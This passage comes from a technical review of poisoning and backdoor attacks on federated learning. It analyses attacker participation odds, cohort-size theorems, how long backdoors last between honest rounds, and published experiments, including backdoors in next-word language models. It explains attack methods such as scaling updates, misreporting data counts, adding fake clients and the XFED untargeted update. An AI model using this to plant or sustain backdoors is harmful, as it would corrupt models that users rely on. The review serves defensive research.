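Many experiments let the attacker take part in several consecutive rounds. If the attacker has probability p of being present in one round, it has probability p^r of being present in r given consecutive rounds. For five rounds, this is about 1 in 44 million if the attacker controls 0.01% of the client pool and about 1 in 850 if it controls 0.1%.

However, an attacker may not care which five rounds these are. The chance that a run of five occurs somewhere in 2,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000 if the attacker controls 0.01% of the pool, but 82% if it controls 0.1%. Short runs are therefore quite realistic for a data-poisoning attacker at the upper end of the practical range, but presence in every round is not.

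Chen and colleagues give two calculations to show how much experiments exaggerate an attacker's presence. Both use 100 clients, of which the server selects 10 per round. In one, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. That number is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in a round, but 69 are enough if it can't.

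The condition is demanding, which matters more than the small difference. It requires a malicious share of at least 40% in almost every round. The attacker needs to control 40 of the 100 clients to average four malicious clients per round, and 36 to have at least one in 99% of rounds.

Chen and colleagues also consider an attack that lasts five rounds. They put its probability at 0.1^5, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible". This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. An attacker who controls several clients needs only one of them to be picked each round, and it can be a different one each time.

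Chen and colleagues consider malicious shares of 1% to 10% realistic for their tests. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, at least one appears in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13%. The 0.001% figure is correct only at the low end of their range, where the attacker has a single client. Their general point still holds for large pools with few compromised phones, as the 1 in 44 million figure shows.

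### What the calculations assume

These results assume that the server draws phones uniformly and independently. Deployed systems depart from this, because phones that are always charging and connected may be selected more often. Let p_B be the probability that a compromised phone takes part in a round and p_H the probability for an honest one. Maric and Abbas then give the expected malicious share of the participants, here in terms of M, as

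$$M_{\text{active}} = \frac{M p_B}{M p_B + (1-M)\,p_H}$$

If compromised phones take part five times as often as honest ones, an attacker with 0.01% of the pool has an effective share of 0.05% and is present in 14% of rounds instead of 3%. A fivefold difference is close to the maximum estimated earlier for Gboard's American English model.

The draws may also depend on one another. If the attacker's phones all become available at the same time of day, its appearances will cluster. The attacker's average share over the training run can stay the same, but long absences and appearances in many consecutive rounds become more likely.

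Another assumption is that all updates have equal weight. If the server weights them by number of training examples instead, it usually has to trust the number that each client reports. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attack in which a client misreports this number. A phone that reports 100 times as much data as each of the other 299 in its cohort gets 25% of the average instead of 0.33%. In the worked case, this would raise the attacker's average share over all rounds from 0.01% to about 0.75%. The server can prevent most of this by capping the number of examples it credits to each client, or by giving every client the same weight.

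The calculations assume a fixed pool, but an attacker may be able to add clients to it. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares attackers who take over real clients with those who create fake ones, and its cost figures work out to one dollar per fake client. In a simulation, adding 378 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones gave the attacker 10% of the pool.

At that price, 0.01% of a pool of 10 million, or 1,000 clients, would cost about $1,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that real phones cost $25 each, so buying that many would cost about $25,000, not counting the work of breaking into their software. They assume that operators can keep fake clients out, and argue that a company whose system lets in millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it deploys federated learning.

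## Theorems on sampled attackers and on forgetting

Sampling can help an attacker, because a random cohort may by chance contain mostly malicious clients, which makes robust aggregation fail. It can also hurt the attacker, because honest training continues in the rounds the attacker misses and may erase the effect of its updates. Researchers have proved theorems about both effects, but their examples mostly have small client pools or large malicious shares, and the results look very different when the numbers come from a large phone system.

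### When malicious clients fill a cohort

Robust aggregation rules such as the trimmed mean need an honest majority in each round. If most of a round's updates come from Byzantine clients, those clients can determine the result, because no rule can distinguish the two groups using only the updates. If fewer than half of all clients are Byzantine, an honest majority is guaranteed when every client trains in every round, but only likely when the server samples clients.

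In the extreme case, each round samples only one client. That client is honest with probability 1 − M, so the clients sampled in all T rounds are honest with probability (1 − M)^T. If 10% of the pool is malicious and training lasts 500 rounds, that probability is about 10^−23.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* gives a cohort size that is large enough to avoid this. Let ε be the acceptable chance that malicious clients make up half or more of the cohort in at least one round. The threshold is

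$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(\tfrac12, M)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(\tfrac12, M) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{4M(1-M)}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. D is the divergence from the earlier bound on the malicious share of a cohort, with that share set to one half. It is large when M is small and falls to zero as M approaches one half. The chance of a half-malicious cohort in one round is at most e^(−nD), so the chance over T rounds is at most T times that. Setting this last bound equal to ε and solving for n gives ln(T/ε)/D. The 4 and the 2 in the formula are there because the number of malicious clients a rule tolerates must be a whole number below n/2.

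For 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence (ε = 0.01), D is 0.511 and ln(4T/ε) is 12.2. Dividing ln(4T/ε) by D and rounding up gives 24, so the threshold is 26 clients per round.

The formula gives a larger cohort than necessary. In a very large pool with the same malicious share, a direct calculation shows that 17 clients are enough. The paper also proves that much smaller cohorts fail, but in this example the proof would apply only to cohorts of one or two clients.

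In the worked case from the probability calculations (cohorts of 300 phones from a pool of 10 million, 0.01% of them compromised), the threshold for 2,000 rounds falls to 6 phones per round. Even this is more than necessary, since a cohort of three would have only about a 0.006% chance of containing two or more attackers in at least one round. A server that picks 300 phones per round would stay above the threshold until the attacker held about 35% of the pool. Malicious majorities are therefore a problem for small federations and small simulations, but hardly for the phone systems that operators have described.

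The paper tests the threshold on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, over 500 rounds. Training failed with cohorts smaller than 30. The formula gives a threshold of 57 here, which also suggests that it is higher than necessary.

The experiment shows how often a cohort contains more malicious clients than the aggregation rule can tolerate, but the simulation was designed so that one such cohort is fatal to the model. When the number of malicious clients was within the limit, they sent updates with the sign reversed. When it exceeded the limit, the simulation set every weight in the model to zero. The type of network used in the test cannot recover from that, because with all weights at zero the training signal reaches only the constants added at the output.

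### A much higher threshold for the remaining error

An honest majority in every round does not remove the attacker's influence completely. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* proves that some error can remain however long training lasts. With a good aggregation rule, it is at most proportional to

$$\frac{m}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

Here m is the number of malicious clients that the rule tolerates per round, and K is the number of training steps each client takes on its own data. σ² measures the noise from training on random examples, and ζ² measures how much honest clients' data differ. Both kinds of variation make malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. More local steps average out the noise but do not reduce the differences between clients.

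The operator wants m/n to be small, but m must be large enough to cover rounds that happen to sample unusually many malicious clients. With 26 clients per round and 10% of the pool malicious, the paper sets m to 11. A trimmed mean that discards the 11 largest and 11 smallest values for each weight therefore averages only the middle four.

No rule of this type can push the error below a level proportional to M. To come within a constant factor of that level, m/n must be close to M, which takes a larger cohort:

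$$n_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2 - M)^2},\ \frac{3}{M}\right\} \ln\frac{4T}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 2$$

Adding clients beyond this size gives little further protection. The two thresholds move in opposite directions when the attacker's share becomes very small, as the next table shows.

| Malicious share of the pool | Rounds | Cohort for an honest majority | Cohort for near-optimal error |
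|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 57 | 186 |
| 10% | 500 | 26 | 369 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 7 | about 40,800 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6 | about 408,000 |

The second threshold is very large at small M because the number of attackers in a cohort must be a whole number. A rule that tolerates even one attacker has an m/n of at least 1/n, and when M is 0.01%, 1/n exceeds M unless the cohort has at least 10,000 phones. Guarding against chance variation over 2,000 rounds raises the requirement further.

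Missing this threshold is not dangerous in itself. In the worked case, a rule that tolerates two attackers among 300 phones has an m/n of 0.67%, which is 67 times the attacker's share of the pool but still small.

A larger gap is that the guarantee does not rule out backdoors. The theorem limits how far training can end up from a point where the honest clients' average error stops improving. Honest data rarely contain the attacker's chosen inputs, so a model can be within this limit and still have a backdoor.

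### Training through a malicious majority

Two other methods allow for rounds in which most of the cohort is malicious. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit how much any round can change the direction of training. Their server keeps a running estimate of the gradient, the vector that shows how the error responds to each weight, and moves the model according to it. In a normal round, each client computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one and sends the difference. The server clips each difference to the length

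$$\lambda = \alpha \, \lVert w_{t+1} - w_t \rVert$$

where α is a constant and the rest is the distance that the model has just moved. It then combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

This works because gradients change little when the model has moved only a little, so the differences honest clients send mostly fit within the bound. The same bound limits what malicious clients can send, even if they make up the whole cohort. As training converges, the model's steps get shorter, which reduces the damage attackers can do per round. In ordinary norm clipping, the bound need not shrink.

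Small errors in the estimate could still add up, so in each round, with probability r, the server replaces its estimate with a new one, computed from gradients that a larger cohort calculates on all their data. This cohort must have an honest majority even if it includes every malicious client in the pool. In the worked case, with 1,000 compromised phones, the cohort must have more than 2,000 phones, which is feasible. If the attacker held 0.1% of the pool, the cohort would need more than 20,000.

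Fresh starts take a lot of computation, so r has to be small. But the training steps the proof allows shrink roughly in proportion to r, and the error that remains when clients have different data grows as 1/r. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* criticises the method for this, because limiting the computation ties r to the amount of data per client. If each phone has 100 examples and normally uses one per round, r would be about 1%, and the remaining error could be 100 times as large as with a fresh start in every round.

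Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method with 15 honest and five malicious clients, from which the server picked a cohort of four each round. The malicious clients behaved honestly until they were a majority of the cohort, then pushed the model back towards its starting point. About 3% of cohorts would contain three or more malicious clients. Without clipping, the attack kept a simple classifier stuck at its starting point. With clipping, the classifier reached the correct solution, although all clients had the same data, which is the easiest case. For neural networks, they propose a simplified version, which also withstood the attack in a test on handwritten digits, but they have no proof for it.

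Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, instead keep the malicious clients in the minority. Their server stores a momentum vector for every client in the pool, which is a running average of the gradients that client has sent. In each round, the server updates the vectors of the sampled clients, slightly shrinks those of the others, and then applies robust aggregation to all of them. The malicious share of these vectors is therefore the same as in the pool, whichever clients are sampled.

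The server must keep a model-sized vector in memory for each client. For a model with a million weights at four bytes each and a pool of 10 million phones, that would take 40 terabytes, and the server would have to recognise each phone when it came back. The proof also requires every client to take part in the first round.

Stored momentum is useful only if it is reasonably recent. In the worked case, 94% of phones would never be sampled again in the 2,000 rounds after the first. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* gives the same reason for not relying on clients' past gradients when the pool is much larger than the cohort.

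Otsuka and colleagues tested 25 clients, five of them malicious, each with a 10% chance of joining a round. Malicious clients would outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. On an image task, ordinary methods with robust aggregation collapsed during the first pass through the data. Delayed momentum reached the highest accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules. The clipping method for neural networks generally avoided collapse but was less accurate, and its results varied widely when clients had different data.

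These tests used a malicious share of 20%, far above what the theorem covers. In a simplified example from Otsuka and colleagues, the theorem allows at most about 0.17% when few clients take part in each round. A share of 0.01% would be within the limit, but a large pool with so few attackers practically never produces a malicious majority.

### Building up a backdoor between honest rounds

If an attacker is usually absent, honest training may undo its progress before it returns. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An attacker takes part in each step with probability p and needs τ malicious steps to make a backdoor work. How long this takes depends on the effect of the honest steps in between.

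If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, it only has to collect τ appearances. Each takes 1/p steps on average, so the expected total is

$$\frac{\tau}{p}$$

If a single honest step wipes out all progress, the attacker needs τ appearances in a row. To complete such a run, it must first complete a run of τ − 1 and then appear once more. If it fails to appear, with probability 1 − p, it starts again from nothing. With E_τ for the expected wait, this gives

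$$E_\tau = E_{\tau-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_\tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_\tau = \frac{1-p^\tau}{(1-p)\,p^\tau}$$

Suppose a backdoor needs 40 malicious rounds and the attacker is present in 3% of rounds, as in the worked case. If the attacker's progress survives the honest rounds in between, the attack takes about 1,350 rounds, which fits into a normal training run. If each honest round erases that progress, the attack takes about 10^61 rounds on average. The table also includes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pool and is present in 26% of rounds.

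| Malicious rounds needed | 3% presence, progress kept | 3% presence, progress lost | 26% presence, progress kept | 26% presence, progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 68 | 1,180 | 8 | 19 |
| 3 | 102 | 39,900 | 12 | 76 |
| 5 | 169 | 46 million | 19 | 1,150 |
| 40 | 1,350 | about 10^61 | 154 | about 10^23 |

Real training lies between the two cases. Suppose each appearance adds one unit of progress and honest training removes a share e of the total each round. Over a long run, an attacker present in a share p of rounds then averages p/e units of progress. At 3% presence, the attacker averages 40 units only if honest training removes less than 0.074% per round, so an implanted effect would take more than 900 rounds to fade by half. In the earlier single-weight example, honest training removed a tenth per round. The same attacker would then average only 0.3 units,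 less than the effect of one appearance.

Seddik and colleagues study a setting in which a model's owner hands each training step to one outside trainer, so their analysis does not directly describe federated averaging. A malicious step there changes the model without dilution. In federated averaging with a cohort of 300, one attacker's update is averaged with 299 honest ones, so a backdoor would probably need many more malicious rounds than it needs malicious steps in their setting.

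### Returning before the backdoor fades

Once a backdoor works, the attacker only has to come back before it fades. If the lifespan is L rounds, the chance that at least one compromised phone takes part during that time is

$$1-(1-M)^{nL}$$

or one minus the chance that the attacker misses L rounds in a row. Lifespans have to come from experiments, and the three below are examples.

| Lifespan L | 300 phones per round, M = 0.01% | 300 phones per round, M = 0.1% | 6,500 phones per round, M = 0.01% |
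|---|---|---|---|
| 11 rounds | 28% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 56 rounds | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 154 rounds | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the worked case, the attacker usually returns too late if the backdoor lasts 11 rounds, but almost always returns in time if it lasts 154. An attacker with ten times as many phones usually returns in time even if the backdoor lasts only 11 rounds. A cohort of 6,500 also brings the attacker back sooner, but it dilutes each update more, so a single return may not refresh the backdoor.

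Every absence of the attacker puts the backdoor at risk again, so a high chance of returning once does not guarantee that the backdoor survives without interruption. The formula for the wait until a run of malicious steps also gives the wait until a run of honest ones. If L honest rounds in a row remove the backdoor and every appearance of the attacker fully restores it, the backdoor in the worked case lasts about 13 rounds on average for L = 11, 148 rounds for L = 56 and 3,400 rounds for L = 154. Only the last is longer than a training run of 2,000 rounds.

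The attacker may not need an unbroken presence, since users receive only the finished model. The attacker then needs only for a compromised phone to have taken part in at least one of the last L rounds of training, and the table gives the probability of this. If progress survives honest steps in the Markov chain, this probability is also the long-run share of time in which the backdoor works, because a backdoor that has just faded needs only one more appearance by a compromised phone.

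The backdoor can work for a far smaller share of the time if honest steps reset the attacker's progress. In a test by Seddik and colleagues on small colour images, two malicious steps were enough to implant a backdoor and 28 honest steps in a row removed it. At those values, an attacker present in 3% of steps would have a working backdoor 57% of the time if progress lasts through honest steps, but only 4% of the time if honest steps reset it. In their simulations, with various shares of malicious trainers among 100, the measured success rates lay between these two cases.

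Honest training alone did not protect a group in which half of the trainers were malicious. The backdoor still worked on 99.5% of the attacker's inputs after 10,000 steps. Seddik and colleagues cut this success rate to 7.2% by having the owner check 10% of the steps, catch 90% of the malicious steps it checked, and then choose the trainers responsible less often.

That defence depends on trainers coming back, and each of the 100 trainers took part about 100 times. In the worked case, the attacker's phones hardly ever return, so a penalty for past behaviour would rarely affect the attacker.

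### A certificate that should improve with clean rounds

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) try to prove that individual predictions are safe from a backdoor. After every round, their server clips the model's weights to a maximum length ρ. It then adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each weight, except after the last round. To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. A clearer vote gives a larger certified radius, which is the largest change that attackers could have made to their training examples without changing the prediction.

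In theory, the certificate does tighten with every clean round after an attack. Xie and colleagues compare the model with an imaginary copy that the attacker never touched. Clipping keeps the two within a distance of 2ρ, and noise makes the range of models that each could become overlap. Both copies then go through the same honest training, which cannot make them easier to tell apart. Each clean round therefore multiplies the bound on the difference between them by

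$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This factor is always less than 1. Because the certified radius grows with one over the square root of the product of these factors, it would eventually exceed any limit.

However, the improvement is far too small to matter with the settings that Xie and colleagues used. Their ρ was at least 2 and their σ was 0.01, so ρ/σ was at least 200 and the factor differed from 1 by less than 10^−8,000. They report that the largest certified radius did not grow with more rounds and attribute this to numerical issues, but exact arithmetic would not have helped because the factor is so close to 1.

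With more noise, clean rounds would enlarge the radius noticeably: at ρ/σ = 3, the factor is 0.9973, and 100 clean rounds would enlarge it by about 14%. But the model for handwritten digits in these tests has 7,840 weights, so the norm of the total noise would be about 30 times that of the clipped weights. Xie and colleagues found that more noise gives larger certified radii but lowers accuracy, and *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off.

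They did observe erosion in their experiments. They trained one model on handwritten digits with a single attack and one without, and the distance between the two shrank in the rounds after the attack. The certificate barely accounts for this because its factor depends only on clipping and noise, not on how strongly honest data correct the model.

The certificate also doesn't cover sampling, because its proof assumes that every client trains in every round. The proof further assumes that all attackers attack in the same round and only in that round, and that the loss function is convex, which rules out most neural networks. The tests used simple classifiers and 20 to 50 clients. Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for each attack if the attackers return at regular intervals, but they did not test this.

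## Experiments with attackers drawn at random

Simulations can include what the theorems leave out, such as deep neural networks and backdoors. In the most relevant ones, the server draws malicious and honest clients at random from the same pool, so the attacker misses some rounds by chance. The results range from almost no damage to backdoors that work on every chosen input. Sampling explains only part of this range, because the experiments also differ in the attacker's aim, the share of clients it controls and the limits on its updates.

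### Random draws against a fixed schedule

Sun and colleagues compared attackers drawn at random with attackers on a fixed schedule. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each and 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model mistake 7s written by 30 particular people, about 300 images in all, for 1s. It controlled either 3.3% of the clients (about 112) or 0.33% (about 11). In the random setup, the server drew these clients at random. In the fixed setup, one malicious client took part in every round when the attacker controlled 3.3% of clients, and in every tenth round when it controlled 0.33%.

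Attacks with randomly drawn attackers and attacks on a fixed schedule gave similar results, with and without a limit of 10 on the length of updates, though the fixed schedule was slightly stronger. One likely reason is that malicious clients selected in the same round split a single update between them, so the extra clients did not strengthen the attack.

The similarity is weak evidence about the effect of long absences, because the experiment had few of them. Even at 0.33%, the average wait between appearances is about 11 rounds, and only one wait in 20 is longer than 30. In the worked example of a large phone system, the average wait was 34 rounds, and one in 20 was longer than 100.

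The attacker's share of the clients mattered much more than the schedule. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack gets weaker once the share falls below 1%. This boundary is rough because one of the two shares they describe is well above 1% and the other is well below it. The smaller share is still 33 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning.

Honest clients in this experiment also held correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so honest training directly counteracted the backdoor. In many other experiments, only the attacker has such examples.

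### A backdoor from about one appearance

A far smaller share of malicious clients can be enough if the server does not clip updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a word-prediction model with 83,293 Reddit users as clients, 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. The attacker multiplied its update by 100 to cancel the dilution from averaging, so it could replace the shared model the first time one of its clients was sampled. When the attacker controlled eight users, or 0.01% of the clients, backdoor accuracy averaged 50% over 100 rounds.

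Multiplying the number of rounds by the cohort size and the attacker's share gives the number of appearances that eight clients can expect:

$$100 \times 100 \times \frac{8}{83{,}293} \approx 0.96$$

There is a 38% chance that none of the attackers takes part. An average of 50% must therefore come from very few appearances whose effect lasted. If each appearance had kept the backdoor working for only 20 rounds, the expected average would have been below 20%.

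Even a permanent backdoor would give an expected average below 50%. Let p ≈ 0.0096 be the chance that the attacker takes part in a given round, and suppose its first appearance makes the backdoor work perfectly from then on. The backdoor works in round t if the attacker has appeared by then, so the expected average is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-(1-p)^t\right) \approx 0.36$$

The average rises to 58% among runs in which the attacker is drawn at least once. The reported 50% is therefore plausible for such a run, but an attacker of this size would often not be drawn in the first 100 rounds.

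Data poisoning without scaling needed many more clients, so an attacker who cannot scale its updates has to take part often. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number as 400 in their introduction and as 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,080, in their results. If clients were sampled at random, at least one attacker would be present in 38% of rounds with 400 clients and in 92% with 2,080.

Clipping has a similar effect. In a separate test with clipping, added noise and 1,000 clients per round, the backdoor remained effective only if at least 5% of the clients in the round, or 50, were malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this realistic, but to reach that number regularly, an attacker would need about 5% of the whole pool, or about 4,200 of the Reddit users instead of eight. The two tests are not fully comparable, because this one measured the backdoor after a single round and doesn't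 show whether an attacker with fewer clients could build one up over many rounds.

### Losses in general accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning under conditions closer to those of federated learning on phones. They simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, sampled 25 or 50 per round, and made 0.1% of clients malicious for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier experiments on untargeted attacks had typically used 50 to 100 clients, all present in every round, with 20% to 50% of them malicious.

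They used three tasks. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters grouped by writer, CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Purchase of shopping records in 100 classes. Their introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Task | Clients | Cohort | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
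| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The introduction and the main results give different accuracy losses on FEMNIST. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy by two percentage points and model poisoning by ten. In the main results, data poisoning lowers it by about five points and model poisoning by about two, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. Swapping the two attacks would not make the figures match. A ten-point loss caused by 0.01% of the clients would be serious, and hard to describe as high robustness.

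The data-poisoning figure is also uncertain because it appears to conflict with a later test. Each malicious FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20. But when Shejwalkar and colleagues later tested how the amount of poisoned data affects the attack, they called the losses on FEMNIST negligible even when malicious clients had 1,000 times as much data as honest ones. They recommend limiting how many examples each client may use, which would prevent such an attack anyway.

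The reported damage also depends on how it is measured. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Against plain averaging, their model-poisoning attacker sends an enormous update that prevents all further learning. If the attacker controls 0.01% of the clients and the server samples 50 per round, it takes 200 rounds on average before a malicious client is selected. If the attacker ruins the FEMNIST model in round 200, the measured loss is only the improvement that the remaining 300 rounds would have brought.

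At this share, the attacker would take part before the last tenth of FEMNIST training in about nine runs out of ten. An operator who notices the collapse can return to a saved copy of the model, and the highest accuracy is then a fair measure of what is left. But the small losses do not show that training survives the attack and converges, although Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that it does.

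Another problem is that 0.01% of the smallest pools is less than one client. It is a tenth of a client in a pool of 1,000 and half a client in a pool of 5,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain in the appendix how they divided the data and trained the networks, but not how they simulated a fraction of a client. They may have made each place in a cohort malicious with a probability of 0.01%, which would imitate a much larger pool.

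Rounding up to one client seems less likely, because one client among 1,000 would take part every 40 rounds on average. It would probably have ruined the CIFAR-10 model long before the model reached 82.9%.

When the server defended with norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the practical attacks lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three tasks. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of the clients malicious, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed. Accuracy kept improving under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm clipping.

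With a cohort of 25 to 50 clients, the server would receive about 125 to 250 malicious updates in that time, so the long run did test repeated attacks. But the two rules that did best may have had an unfair advantage, since both rely on the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server doesn't know.

### Whether sampling explains the robustness

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to client sampling, because many rounds include no compromised client. If that were the main protection, sampling more clients per round should make attacks more damaging, since more rounds would include a compromised client. In their own test, changing the number of clients sampled had no noticeable effect, with one exception. They correctly explain that the attacker's expected share of the updates stays the same.

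However, the test has limited power to detect an effect of cohort size because only 1% of clients were malicious. At that share, robust rules lost less than one point in most settings, so there was little damage for cohort size to change.

The experiment with organisations instead of phones gives better evidence. All 50 organisations trained in every round, so sampling gave no protection. A small percentage of the people who supplied the organisations' data were malicious, and their data poisoning had a negligible effect even with plain averaging. The small share of malicious data therefore seems enough to explain the robustness to data poisoning.

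The exception was model poisoning of plain averaging, which became more damaging with larger cohorts. In this case sampling only delays the first malicious update, and with cohorts as large as Gboard's the delay would typically be a round or two. The small losses under plain averaging depend on small cohorts, so operators should not rely on losses staying small.

### Backdoors with a tenth of the clients

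*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test system for backdoor attacks, because earlier papers had used such different settings. The server draws clients at random, and malicious clients attack whenever they are drawn. But because 10% of all clients are malicious, at least one attacker is present in 67% of rounds on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round, and in 96% on FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients and 30 per round.

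The attack began after the model had converged (after 2,000 clean rounds for CIFAR-10). It lasted 300 rounds, and 300 clean rounds followed. The next table gives the average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the lifespan above 50%. The lifespan could not exceed about 300 rounds because the experiment ended after the 300 clean rounds.

| Task and trigger | Accuracy, plain averaging | Lifespan, plain averaging | Accuracy, norm clipping | Lifespan, norm clipping |
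|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 48.9% | 127 |
| CIFAR-10, pattern split between clients | 37.8% | 0 | 9.5% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, rare images | 46.6% | 0 | 46.8% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 90.0% | 299 |
| FEMNIST, fixed pattern | 65.2% | 48 | 66.9% | 51 |
| FEMNIST, pattern split between clients | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| FEMNIST, rare images | 91.6% | 198 | 93.8% | 184 |
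| FEMNIST, optimised pattern (A3FL) | 60.1% | 40 | 64.7% | 78 |

The split pattern gives the clearest evidence of how participation affects an attack. In the original experiments, which forced the attackers into the same rounds, it was stronger than a single fixed pattern. Dao and colleagues found the opposite when they drew attackers at random. When they restored the synchronised selection, the attack became stronger and lasted longer. They compared the same attack under both selection methods, so they could attribute the difference to selection.

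A high success rate can come partly from the trigger itself rather than from poisoning. Another attack, IBA, trains a second network to generate the trigger, and it reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 with or without clipping. But its trigger already fooled the model on up to 60% of the test images before the attacker sent any malicious update, because the generator had learned to exploit weaknesses of the clean model. An attacker can train such a generator after being drawn once, or perhaps without being drawn at all if it can get the model another way.

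A backdoor's lifespan also depends on the server learning rate. In a test with the fixed pattern, a rate of 0.1 made the backdoor slower to take hold but longer-lasting, because each round changed the model less. At higher rates, the backdoor took hold faster, but honest clients' updates also erased it faster once the attack ended. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

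They also attacked two language models, using scaled updates for 200 rounds. One was a next-word model with the same 83,293 Reddit users as Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The other classified the sentiment of tweets from 660,120 users. Backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% on both and remained there for 200 clean rounds.

These pools are large, but the attacker controlled a tenth of each. In the Reddit experiment, the attacker had about 8,300 clients instead of eight, and an average round included ten of them. The experiment confirms that backdoors in language models can be durable, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who is absent from most rounds.

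### Ideal and practical conditions

Chen and colleagues studied how much unrealistic assumptions exaggerate the danger of backdoor attacks. They tested six attacks on image, text and tabular data, using plain averaging and 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. They averaged backdoor accuracy over the last 10% of rounds and measured how much it fluctuated, because success in the final round alone may be luck.

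Several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets under ideal conditions, but results depended much more on the dataset under practical conditions. Several attacks still succeeded on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On Texas100, which contains hospital records, an attack that used rare examples remained effective, while three others did much worse.

Increasing the share of malicious clients did not always make the attack more effective. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the split trigger reached high backdoor accuracy at one share but did worse at others. The model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably have noticed.

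Chen and colleagues partly attribute the gap to random participation and smaller malicious shares. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the two conditions differ in other ways. Clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections under ideal conditions, but all three varied between clients under practical conditions. According to the description of the experiments, both conditions had the same number of clients, cohort size and malicious shares, and the server drew malicious clients at random in both.

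The gap therefore mainly measures the effect of differences between clients. Participation may also have changed slightly, because clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the others. To isolate the effect of random participation, Chen and colleagues would have had to compare random draws with a fixed schedule on the same data and devices, as Sun and colleagues did.

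Chen and colleagues rule out scaled updates as too conspicuous, yet one of their six attacks is the model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which depends on scaling. They do not report any scaling factors. If they left out scaling, that would help explain why this attack was largely ineffective on Purchase100.

### Untargeted attackers who do not coordinate

Random draws hardly weaken an attacker who controls a large share of the clients. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an untargeted attack in which compromised clients never communicate. Each client first computes an honest update u from its own data. It then adds a step of length μ in the opposite direction:

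$$u_{\text{mal}} = u - \mu \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

If μ is larger than the length of u, the result points in the opposite direction to honest training. To choose a length that will not look suspicious, the client takes the median change in each of the shared model's weights between rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. It sets μ to the length of the resulting vector.

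In their cross-device test on handwritten characters, Mouri and colleagues simulated 50,000 clients and had the server draw 500 per round. They set the share of malicious clients at 20%. The attack cut accuracy by about 61 percentage points when the server used plain averaging and 21 when it used the trimmed mean. FLTrust, a defence that compares clients' updates with one computed from trusted data on the server, kept the drop below two points.

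The server drew only 1% of the clients per round, but every round included attackers. The average was 100, and the number would fall between about 82 and 118 in 19 rounds out of 20. The effect on the model is almost the same as training with every client when 20% of them are malicious. The experiment therefore uses a realistic sampling rate but does not test whether sampling protects the model.

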